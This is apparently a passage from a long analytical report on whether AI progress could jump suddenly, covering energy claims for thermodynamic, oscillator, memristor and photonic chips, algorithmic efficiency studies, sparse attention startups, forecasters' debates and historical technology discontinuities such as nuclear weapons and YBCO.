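They estimate this is about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, would need for images of similar quality. The comparison favors the GPU in one respect, since it assumes the efficiency on the manufacturer's specification sheet. However, they built and measured only the circuit that produces random bits. They simulated the rest on GPUs and estimated its energy use from physical models. The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use* reported the paper's journal publication in July 2026 and noted the same limitation.

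The task was also very easy, since it used only small pictures of clothing reduced to pure black and white. For small colour photographs, the team had to add a conventional neural network to translate between images and the grid's binary values. The combined system matched a conventional network about ten times the size of the one it contained, so a modestly harder task cut the energy saving from 10,000-fold to about tenfold. Jelinčič and colleagues call the combined system a naive first attempt and expect to improve on it, but they found that larger grids work better only if each cell has more connections, which are harder to build.

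Other simulations give even larger ratios. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates that a thermodynamic computer could recognise a handwritten digit using about 0.4 femtojoules, over ten million times less than a digital chip, "if realized in hardware". Such ratios depend heavily on the machine chosen for comparison. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026), which pairs a probabilistic computer with a GPU, lists published GPU speeds of 50 to 300 billion random numbers a second, but its own test of an Nvidia A100 reached about a trillion. Using the published speeds would have overstated the new hardware's advantage by a factor of 3 to 20.

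ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, reports that the startup Normal Computing has produced a working thermodynamic chip called CN101. But the physicist David Wolpert compares the field's present stage to the invention of the transistor, and says in *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool* (Communications of the ACM) that the field will probably take decades to reach its full potential.

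### Coupled oscillators

An oscillator is a circuit that repeats a cycle, like a metronome, and connected oscillators pull each other towards a common rhythm. In the Kuramoto model, the standard description of this behaviour, the position θ of each oscillator in its cycle changes at the rate

dθ_i/dt = ω_i + Σ K_ij sin(θ_j − θ_i)

where ω is its natural speed and K is the strength of each connection. Training chooses the connection strengths so that the network settles into useful patterns. The idea is related to associative memory, which stores patterns and answers a partial or noisy input with the closest match. *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) traces hardware of that kind back to 1972.

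Unconventional AI's *Un-0* describes an image generator that the startup released in June 2026, which uses the Kuramoto model. The oscillators start at random positions, and a smaller group set to fixed positions steers them towards a category such as shoes or trains. A decoder then turns their final positions into pixels. According to Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient*, quadrupling the number of oscillators to 4,096 improved the score on small colour photographs from 11.01 to 8.76 (lower is better), about as good as some well-known image generators when they first appeared. The company acknowledges that conventional generators still produce better images.

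Un-0 ran as a simulation on ordinary chips, so it is evidence that oscillators can generate images but not that they save energy. The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* pointed out that the 1,000-fold saving was a projection, and it is still a goal. In October 2026, CNA's *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development* reported that Unconventional AI had developed its first test chip and nearly finished a second. Its founder, Naveen Rao, had originally expected three years of research and five years to a product, and he credits AI tools with the faster progress.

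Oscillators could also replace just part of a conventional network. In June 2026, the American Institute of Physics described a design in which oscillators handle the first stage of an image classifier. The hybrid reached 92% accuracy, compared with 93% for the all-software version. Its designers have not yet built the full array or the amplifiers and readout circuits around it, all of which will use energy too.

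### Memristors, analog memory and light

A memristor is a component that keeps the resistance set by an earlier current, so it can store a number. Applying a voltage to it produces a current equal to the voltage multiplied by its conductance (the inverse of resistance). Wires that join many memristors add up their currents. A grid of memristors can therefore do a neural network's multiplications and additions where it stores the numbers, saving much of the energy needed to fetch them.

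A Cambridge team led by Babak Bakhit made a memristor from hafnium oxide with added strontium and titanium. Many older designs switch by forming tiny conducting threads, which behave unpredictably, whereas this one changes resistance at the boundaries between layers. IO+'s *New brain-like chip could slash AI energy use by 70%* (2026) reports a switching current about a million times lower than in conventional oxide memristors, and a possible energy saving for AI of at most 70%. A 70% saving would make the whole system about 3.3 times as efficient. This gain is much smaller than the million-fold reduction in current because that reduction applies to one component and is measured against other memristors, which data centres hardly use.

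Computing in memory can still bring substantial gains. *ASSERT* (2026) cites an in-memory system for generating images that was over 100 times as fast and energy-efficient as an Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card from 2020. In analog versions, however, a component that stores a slightly wrong value repeats the same error every time, and these errors can build up over the many steps of generating an image. *ASSERT* proposes varying the randomness of each step to limit their effect.

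Physicists at Loughborough University use a material's own behaviour to process signals that change over time. The university's *Brain-inspired chip could make some AI tasks up to 2,000 times more* reports that this can be up to 2,000 times more energy-efficient than conventional methods, though only for some tasks.

Photonic computing uses light instead of electric current. In a system from UCLA, a digital network encodes random noise as a pattern, and light passing through specially shaped optical layers turns the pattern into an image. UCLA Samueli's *Sustainable Generative AI* (2025) contrasts these two stages with the hundreds or thousands of steps that many digital generators need. ZME Science's *A light based AI can generate images using almost no energy* reports that the system uses a few thousandths of a joule per image, compared with hundreds or thousands of joules for digital models.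 The team made the images with light, which is stronger evidence than a simulation, but only of limited subjects such as handwritten digits, butterflies and faces. A commercial image generator has to respond to almost any request, so the two energy figures are for different tasks.

More general optical networks are at an earlier stage. In August 2026, engineers published a design for a nanostructure that could be a building block for them, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Tiny quantum nanostructures could make AI less of an energy hog*.

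### From the laboratory to the data centre

If one of these devices made the main AI chips 1,000 times more efficient, and those chips used 40% of the power in a 100-megawatt data centre, their consumption would fall from 40 megawatts to 0.04. The rest of the facility would still use 60 megawatts, so the total would fall by only about 40%, to 60.04 megawatts. The same arithmetic applies to cost shares.

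The 40% is realistic. Epoch AI used specifications for Nvidia's GB200 systems to estimate where the power goes when an AI data centre runs at its peak:

| Use | Share of facility power |
|---|---|
| GPUs | 41% |
| Other parts of the servers, such as processors, links and storage | 22% |
| Switches and other computing equipment outside the servers | 9% |
| Cooling, lighting and electrical losses | 29% |

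(The shares do not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.) Equipment that produced less heat would also need less cooling. If cooling and electrical losses shrank in proportion to the power used by the computing equipment, the total would fall by 57% instead of 41%.

Electricity makes up only about 7% of the cost of AI computing, so a 41% cut in power would reduce the total cost by about 3%. The benefit would be greater where power is a bottleneck, because the same supply could run 1.7 times as much computing, or 2.3 times with the savings on cooling. At the trend of 40% improvement a year, those gains equal 1.5 to 2.5 years of progress, compared with about 20 years for the chip's 1,000-fold gain. This assumes that each unit of computing still needs as much memory and networking as before. A design that also moved less data would save more. One that was much cheaper to manufacture could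 have a far larger effect, because servers and networking account for most of the cost, but the claims for the new devices are mainly about energy.

Software adds another delay. Developers designed large language models for GPUs, and Jelinčič and colleagues argue that AI algorithms would probably have evolved differently if another kind of hardware had been popular. A chip based on noise or oscillators therefore needs new algorithms and programming tools. Supporters have tested these ideas mainly on small images and simple signals, and success on those does not show that a language model would run well on the same hardware.

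Manufacturing takes years even for conventional designs. Bolt Graphics, a graphics chip startup, announced its Zeus processor in March 2025 and switched on a test chip in October 2026. Engadget's *Bolt Graphics powers on its first Zeus GPU* reports that volume production is not expected before 2028, and that the final chip will be completely different from the one tested. A device made with unfamiliar materials would also need a new manufacturing process. Hafnium oxide has an advantage because chip factories already use it.

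Forecasters should therefore normally have at least a year or two of warning between a working test chip and large-scale use. Unconventional AI's progress suggests that AI tools can shorten the research stage, but they don't add factory capacity. Bolt chose a manufacturing process from 2020 to avoid competing for the limited supply of silicon wafers, and a successful new AI chip would need capacity in the same crowded factories.

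## New algorithms

A new algorithm can spread much faster than a new material or processor because it needs no factory and runs on chips that data centres already own. It consists of mathematics and code, so copying it costs almost nothing. If a new chip does ten times as much work as an old one and operators replace a tenth of their chips with it, total computing power rises 1.9-fold (0.9 + 0.1 × 10). An algorithm that needs a tenth as many operations has the effect of a tenfold rise, because every chip can run it at once.

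Developers can adopt a new algorithm within months. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a comparable one called R1 in January 2025. Some delays remain because most new methods require developers to train a new model, which takes weeks or months, and because companies often keep their best methods secret. If a method speeds up only part of the computation, the overall saving also depends on that part's share of the total.

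Most past improvements to language-model algorithms have been small. The few large ones brought bigger savings as developers used more computation, so they were hard to recognise at first.

### Where past gains came from

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that training algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They measured each one by its compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more computation the old method needs to reach the same loss as the new one. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word of unfamiliar text.

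Gundlach and colleagues began with a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, relates each word in a passage directly to the others and is the design behind nearly all current language models. Gundlach's team swapped one component at a time for an alternative, retrained the model, and compared how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss.

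| Component | What it does | Gain from the better version |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87-fold |
| Optimiser | Decides how to adjust the parameters during training | 1.67-fold |
| Position encoding | Tells the model the order of the words | 1.44-fold |
| Activation function | Transforms the output of each unit | 1.17-fold |
| Learning-rate schedule | Changes the size of the adjustments over time | under 1.05-fold |

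Multiplying such figures overstates the total. When the team restored four older components at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much computation, although the separate tests implied 3.55 times. They attribute this to older components working worse in a modern design than they did alongside other components from their time.

The team also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, the leading design before 2017. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of it. At small scale, the tested innovations, including the switch from LSTM to Transformer, gave a combined 7.9-fold gain. When the team added published estimates for better training text and other changes it had not tested, the total rose to about 76-fold, still far below 22,000.

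To explain the difference, they trained Transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They then fitted a curve to the best results at each amount of compute, C:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because language is partly unpredictable. The exponent a determines how quickly the remaining loss shrinks as compute grows. It was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for an early-style Transformer and 0.093 for a modern one. Suppose a Transformer trained with compute C performs as well as an LSTM trained with G times as much. Setting the two curves equal shows how G grows:

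G is proportional to C^(0.089 ÷ 0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.33

The early Transformer's advantage roughly doubles each time compute grows tenfold. The early and later Transformers have nearly equal scaling exponents, so the components added after 2017 give roughly the same gain at any scale.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as the budget of a notable model in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold:

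| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes with the same gain at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |

(The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply: ln 352 ÷ ln 3,360 = 72%.)

The better balance between model size and the amount of training text also matters more at large scale. In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised developers to use most of their extra compute to make models bigger. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results at the scale of the 2020 experiments and differ substantially only at larger scales.

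Most of the 3,360-fold gain therefore required more computation as well as new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that they attribute to Moore's law over ten years.

### What the extrapolation rests on

The largest of these experiments used a little over 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 estimates extend the curves by a factor of roughly 100,000. Over that range, small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain. If the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves still matching the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain could be as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold.

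The curves fit the measured points closely, so the main doubt is whether the LSTMs could have performed better. Researchers spent years learning how to scale up Transformers but published very little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might give LSTMs a steeper curve and shrink the Transformer's advantage. But across the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues tried, the two changes that depend on scale still accounted for most of the progress.

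Other evidence suggests they may have understated the effect of scale. They assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains, 7-fold at 10²² operations and 20-fold at 10²⁰. Their estimates differ, but in both studies the gain rises with compute.

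Better training text also accounts for some of the progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han combined published model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer text gave a 12-fold gain and newer designs gave a 3.7-fold gain, measured on ten fairly easy tests. Changing both gave about a 15-fold gain over six years, or 1.57-fold per year. This supports the finding that design changes since the Transformer have helped little at small scale. However, much research on model design aims to keep very large training runs stable, and small experiments cannot measure that benefit.

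According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some common assumptions could change certain estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten. The share of progress that comes from large inventions is at least as uncertain.

### Why a large gain can look small at first

Researchers usually test new ideas on small models because large training runs are expensive. Suppose a method cuts the compute needed for a full-sized run by a factor of 100, and its advantage grows with scale as the Transformer's did. In a test with one ten-thousandth of the compute, the method would show only about a fivefold saving, and with one millionth it would show none. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms might do worse than existing ones in small tests but better at large scale.

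More compute makes new algorithms easier to find. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. With the compute available by then, even a badly built Transformer might beat an LSTM 100-fold, and researchers could hardly miss a difference that large.

The Transformer was probably a jump even at 2017 budgets, at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate it gave a 77-fold gain. If algorithmic efficiency grew 2.83-fold a year, as the 2024 analysis found, that gain equals 4.2 years of progress. The jump may have been larger relative to the earlier trend, because the 2.83-fold rate includes the Transformer's contribution. But a forecaster in 2017 would have had trouble seeing how important the Transformer was, since most of the eventual gain came later, as budgets grew.

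This also makes it hard to tell whether algorithms are still improving. Gundlach and colleagues compare the same series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models with two baselines. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold, assuming the gain from mixture-of-experts is constant. Efficiency can therefore rise steadily because of one old invention and growing budgets, without any new discoveries.

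### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are the clearest recent break in the trend. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training reinforces whatever led to correct ones. Gundlach and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the improvement is equivalent to using ten times more training compute, though the models cost much more to run.

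If effective compute grows 30-fold a year, a tenfold gain equals about eight months of progress. That is close to the nine-month jump in Epoch's capability index when these models appeared, though the faster growth that followed mattered more.

Reinforcement learning was decades old by 2024, and it may have worked so well that year because the underlying models had improved. The training strengthens successful attempts, and a model that solves one problem in a hundred produces far more of them than a model that solves one in a billion. Forethought reports that small models reach a lower ceiling with reinforcement learning and thinks that its benefits probably grow with scale, but nobody has measured the gain as a function of compute. If Forethought is right, a known method that has failed for years can start working once models pass some level of ability, and a list of new inventions would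 not include that kind of advance.

### DeepSeek's low-cost models

DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, which it valued at $5.6 million. After DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. The $5.6 million excluded earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying the chips, but many people compared it with the whole budgets of American companies.

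Training compute allows a fairer comparison. A common estimate is six operations per parameter in use per token, which is a word or part of a word. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier with broadly similar performance, used 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 11.5 times as many.

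An 11.5-fold gain equals about 1.4 years of progress if algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Epoch estimates. V3 came out five months after Llama, so it was nearly a year ahead of the trend. But Llama was easy to beat on this measure because Meta had chosen not to use mixture of experts, which other developers had published years before. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival developer Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3 was close in performance to American models seven to ten months older and that its cost was roughly on trend. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but the compute figures also suggest that DeepSeek mostly continued the trend. The surprise was that a Chinese company with limited access to advanced chips had kept up with it.

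### Cheaper attention

The best-documented claim of a more efficient design in 2026 concerns attention, the step in which a Transformer compares each token with the others. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. Sparse attention compares only the pairs that seem relevant, but finding those pairs also takes computation. In late 2025, DeepSeek introduced a version that uses a small "indexer" to choose them. According to Verdict's *Could Sparse Attention become the future of generative AI?*, this version allowed DeepSeek to roughly halve its prices, although a competitor points out that the indexer's computation still grows with the square of the text's length.

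That competitor is Subquadratic, a Miami startup that launched in May 2026 with $29 million in funding, as The Next Web reported. The company says the computation its method needs grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) reports that, on a text of a million tokens, the method needs 64.5 times less computation than full attention and runs 56 times faster than FlashAttention-2, a widely used implementation. The company built the model by replacing the attention step in an existing open model and continuing training on about a trillion tokens.

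Subquadratic has some independent support. Clubic's *Une startup affirme avoir une IA plus rapide et moins chère* reports that the testing firm Appen obtained the source code for the attention step and confirmed the 56-fold speed-up. Appen could test the model itself only through its online interface, without access to its parameters or training data. Verdict and ECOticias' *Perhaps the greatest breakthrough for the future of AI* (2026) report that Appen found almost perfect retrieval at 6 million and 12 million tokens, but Clubic writes that Appen tested nothing beyond 2 million. Retrieval means finding one fact hidden in a long text, which is much easier than reasoning about the whole text. Clubic quotes Will Depue, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that the public evidence did not yet show that the company had solved the problem.

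The 56-fold figure also applies only to attention. If attention accounts for 10% of a model's computation, reducing it 64.5-fold cuts the total by about 10%. If it accounts for 90%, as it might on a very long text, the total falls almost ninefold. The method could therefore greatly reduce the computation needed to process whole libraries of documents but barely change the amount needed for short questions.

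The response times of the company's next model are consistent with its claim about length. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, the model starts to answer after 10.28 seconds on a million tokens and after 45 seconds on 4 million. Four times as much text takes 4.4 times as long, whereas full attention would take close to 16 times as long once attention made up most of the computation. The earlier model was behind the best models in general ability, scoring 85.4% on a test of graduate-level science compared with 93.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

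Other groups are working on the same problem. *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (Millidge, 2026) describes a method that arranges summaries of the text in a tree, so the model can search from the top down instead of checking every token. Developers can add it to an existing model with only a billion tokens of further training. Millidge reports that performance holds up on long-text, reasoning and programming tests, but the advantage beyond a million tokens is a prediction from a model of the method's performance.

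The record of past claims is a reason for some caution. The LessWrong post *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* lists several earlier designs that supporters promoted as solutions, including Mamba and RWKV. It notes that most models with 7 billion parameters still use full attention and that no leading model uses a pure Mamba design. According to Clubic, another startup, Magic.dev, raised about €430 million in 2024 on similar promises and never published results at the scale it had claimed. Sparse attention has already lowered the price of long inputs, but nothing so far suggests a jump in general capability.

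### The dispute over a missing algorithm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, argue that a far better algorithm than today's is still undiscovered. Their main evidence is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts and, in childhood, learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs. So an efficient way of learning exists, and engineers might find it or something as good. Byrnes expects it to be fairly simple and to need little hardware, perhaps a single consumer graphics card. Yudkowsky adds that a human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's but can do far more, which suggests to him that ability can rise abruptly past some threshold.

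If they are right, the chips already installed would make the effects of the discovery much more sudden. All the AI chips sold by 2025 need about 30 GW of power. If each chip drew 1.5 kW, including its share of cooling, and could run one human-level system, those chips could run about 20 million copies as soon as somebody had a working program.

Some people who expect less extreme outcomes also think that current methods lack something. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that developers have made much progress in getting models to learn from fewer examples, and attributes models' gains to better and broader data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in late 2025 that the field was moving from an age of scaling to a new age of research, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He was not a neutral observer, because his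 company had already raised $3 billion.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects progress to be smoother because when a goal is obviously valuable, many people try many approaches, leaving few large gains for one small group to find. A new method usually starts out worse than the old one, and in an important field people notice it and invest in it well before it overtakes the old one. Forecasters can then watch it catch up, as they could with solar power and digital computers. Christiano has said that AI could reasonably look quite different from today's within 20 years, but that this is fairly unlikely within five.

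Critics reply that software goes from idea to working product faster than solar panels do, and that an AI system could be dangerous before it was polished enough to sell. They also argue that a new idea may change the growth rate without causing a visible jump, so forecasts can fail even when progress looks smooth. Reasoning models are a good example of this.

The view in Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper is closer to Christiano's. Shah and colleagues plan for AI built within the current paradigm because they see no mature rival to it. They also assume that progress will be approximately continuous, so they can test safety methods as capability grows and prepare only for the next few increases in scale. They concede that if AI went in one step from chatbots to replacing all human economic activity, they would very likely be unprepared for some major problem.

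DeepSeek and sparse attention support Christiano's view of crowded fields. Several groups are pursuing attention methods that use less compute, and none has a secret lead large enough to change the overall trend. The Transformer fits his view less well. Researchers had worked with LSTMs since 1997 and took 20 years to find a design that scaled much better. The field was far smaller then, so Christiano could reasonably expect a similar discovery to come faster today. But a crowded field can still miss a method if everyone tests it on models too small to show its advantage.

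The record gives less support to Byrnes's claim about modest hardware, because the largest known gains depended on large amounts of compute and progress at small scale was slow. It does not refute him, since it covers ways of training language models and he expects a different kind of learning. The brain shows that such learning is possible, but not that anyone is close to reproducing it. Each person also starts learning with a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and engineers might need a lot of computation to find a comparable design.

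DeepMind's assumption of continuity is most plausible when researchers find a scale-dependent method early, because capability then rises gradually as budgets grow. If they found it late, the whole gain would come at once. In Forethought's example, a 100-fold gain from a Transformer discovered in 2026 would equal about 16 months of progress if effective compute grew 30-fold a year, and a 1,000-fold gain would equal two years. Researchers would probably soon find a method with such a large advantage at today's budgets. The harder case is a method that starts to work only at scales developers have just reached, because nobody could have tested it before and all the chips it needs would already be running.

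## How often technologies have jumped in the past

The history of other technologies gives a rough starting estimate of how often AI progress might jump. The largest study of past jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in April 2020. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports that among 37 trends (38 in the group's summary figures), ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and five brought between ten and a hundred years. A randomly chosen technology is probably less likely to jump than these, because the researchers were looking for jumps. None of the ten largest jumps was in a measure of cost.

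### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

AI Impacts began with inventions that might have caused a jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. Its researchers thought of some themselves, found others online and offered bounties for suggestions from the public. For each invention they chose measures with enough historical data, such as pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day for the cotton gin. At each point in a data series, they decided whether a straight line or an exponential curve better described the data so far, and they counted a jump if the new point came more than ten years earlier than that trend predicted.

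The count depends on those decisions about curves. Land speed records contain no jumps if a single line covers the whole history, but four jumps of 12 to 25 years if several shorter lines cover it. Grace therefore judged separately whether the trend before each jump was regular enough for the jump to stand out clearly. The search found 88 jumps from 63 events, but only 20 of the jumps passed her test. Fourteen of those 20 exceeded a century, and ten events caused those 14.

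| Event | Measure | Years of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
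| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBCO, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

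On average, a trend had one such jump per thousand years, but these jumps accounted for 14% of its progress.

The growth rate also changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, forecasters who see a jump should also expect faster growth afterwards, as happened when reasoning models appeared in 2024.

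### Why the result is an upper bound

AI Impacts studied only trends in which someone suspected a jump, and 32% of them had at least one clear jump of over a century. This selection inflated the figure by an unknown amount, so it shouldn't be applied to all technology. The group calls it a loose upper bound on the frequency of jumps in similar trends. Some errors lower the figure instead. For instance, the researchers followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period.

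Poor data can also create apparent jumps. Two obscure cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 each look like an advance of over a thousand years, possibly because records of the machines between them have been lost.

Fame is a weak guide to which technologies jumped, so a list of famous inventions would be a bad way to estimate how often jumps happen. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling and fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used the drug widely. Whitney's cotton gin may have been 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but American cotton production was growing just as fast before it as after.

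The number of jumps found also depends on the choice of measures. Four of the ten events in the table concern speed across the Atlantic, and a group that used fewer transatlantic measures would have found fewer. The yearly rate depends on which years it includes. Averaging the rates of the separate trends gives 0.1% a year, but pooling every year of every trend gives about 0.02%, because a few series include thousands of early years with poor data. Most of the jumps happened after 1800, but they do not seem to have become more frequent since then. Seven of the nine clear ones since 1900 had happened by 1960.

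### What caused the jumps

Nuclear weapons were a jump because they used a new physical phenomenon. An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from roughly 0.5 to 2 on this scale, or two doublings. In 1945 the Nagasaki bomb reached about 4,500, which is about eleven more doublings. At the earlier pace, those would have taken about 5,600 years (AI Impacts gets about 7,000 from its own fit).

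A nucleus stores far more energy for its mass than a chemical bond does, so even a crude nuclear bomb was bound to far outperform TNT. A chain reaction also needs a minimum mass of material, which ruled out a series of small, weak versions in between. Grace adds two reasons for the jump that don't come from physics. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. And by the time anyone understood that such a weapon was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build.

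The discovery of the superconductor YBCO (yttrium barium copper oxide) also depended on new science, but it did not involve a giant project. The first known superconductor, mercury, superconducts only below 4.2 kelvin (K). Over the next 75 years the record rose to about 30 K, and physicists understood the standard theory of 1957 to rule out superconductivity at much higher temperatures. Then Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller turned from metal alloys to oxides containing copper. In 1986 they found one that superconducted below around 30 K, which was surprising mainly because it was a ceramic. YBCO followed a year later, at over 90 K. At the earlier pace of 0.41 K a year, that rise of nearly 60 K would have taken about 140 years.

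Similar materials, known as cuprates, took the record superconducting temperature to about 125 K by 1988, and the average pace rose to 5.7 K a year. A forecaster who trusted the 30 K limit would have given this rise almost no chance. The 1986 discovery gave only a year's warning of the big jump.

The transatlantic flight and the intercontinental missile were easier to foresee. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919 because no aircraft could fly far enough. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, had a top speed of about 30 mph, roughly what the fastest liner averaged in 1909. With enough range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. When Alcock and Brown flew across non-stop in a modified bomber in 1919, they went about four times as fast as the record liner, because the record now reflected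 sixteen years of improvement in aircraft speed.

With missiles, the physics links range to speed. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight like a thrown stone, so it can reach a distant target only if it starts fast enough. Ignoring air and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45° to cover a distance d moves over the ground at

speed = √(g × d ÷ 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 3,000 km, roughly the width of the Atlantic at its narrower points, that gives 3.8 km a second, or about 7,500 knots. (Grace puts the minimum at about 7,000.) The fastest aircraft in the series managed 288 knots in 1945, so the first missile to cross the ocean had to beat the record many times over. Anyone who plotted rocket speeds in the early 1950s could have seen the jump coming, though not its exact date.

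The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it needed no new science and crossed no such threshold. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, a celebrated Victorian engineer, built it because he thought an enormous ship would be a good idea. Its holds were never full, and it ran at a loss for years until its owners sold it in 1864 to lay telegraph cable. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

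Even the size of this jump is uncertain. There is no long record of the largest ships, so the researchers compared the Great Eastern with the Royal Navy's biggest warships. It was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in warship size. But the warships' growth rate was rising, and a hyperbola (a curve that climbs towards infinity at a fixed date, here the late 1860s) fits them better. The Great Eastern was 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The Paris Gun may have been a similar case of somebody paying for an extreme design. It fired shells 25 miles up, against a previous record of about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city, and Germany built it mainly to frighten Parisians.

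### A survey of 50 technologies

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by starting from a list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. In *Added techprior database* (2020), he classified 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, including aviation, candles, condoms and roller coasters. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the definite or possible jumps as big, which is 24% of the list. If only a third of those 12 would pass the stricter test that AI Impacts used, the figure falls to 8%.

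He calculated his yearly rate from waiting times. He left out printing, which jumped in 1450, and measured the wait for each of the other eleven technologies from 1750 or from the technology's birth, whichever was later. The waits ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88, so a technology that jumps at some point has about a 1% chance of doing so in any given year. Nobody knows beforehand which technologies will jump, and for one picked at random the chance is 8–24% of that 1% each year, or roughly 1–2% over a decade.

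Sempere raised both figures for AI. He put the chance that it ever has a large, clear jump at 30%, and the yearly chance at 2% if it does. Together these give a 5.5% chance of a jump over a decade. He said he had relied on his experience as a forecaster rather than a formal method, and that more thought might change the numbers substantially. He raised them partly because GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, might already have been a jump. Critics answered that its accuracy at predicting text lay on a curve that OpenAI had measured beforehand. If anything jumped, it was the model's size, which was ten times that of the largest model four months earlier.

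Other critics attacked the classification itself. One thought it was nearly useless, because a historian who digs enough in the archives can make any development look gradual. In this critic's view, the important question is whether a development takes other people by surprise, as large Western ships did in Japan. Sempere replied that he had not made sudden developments look gradual. He counted radar as a jump even though it went through several versions during the Second World War, because progress was so fast and German submarines became much less effective. If he had made some jumps look gradual, his count of 12 out of 50 would be too low.

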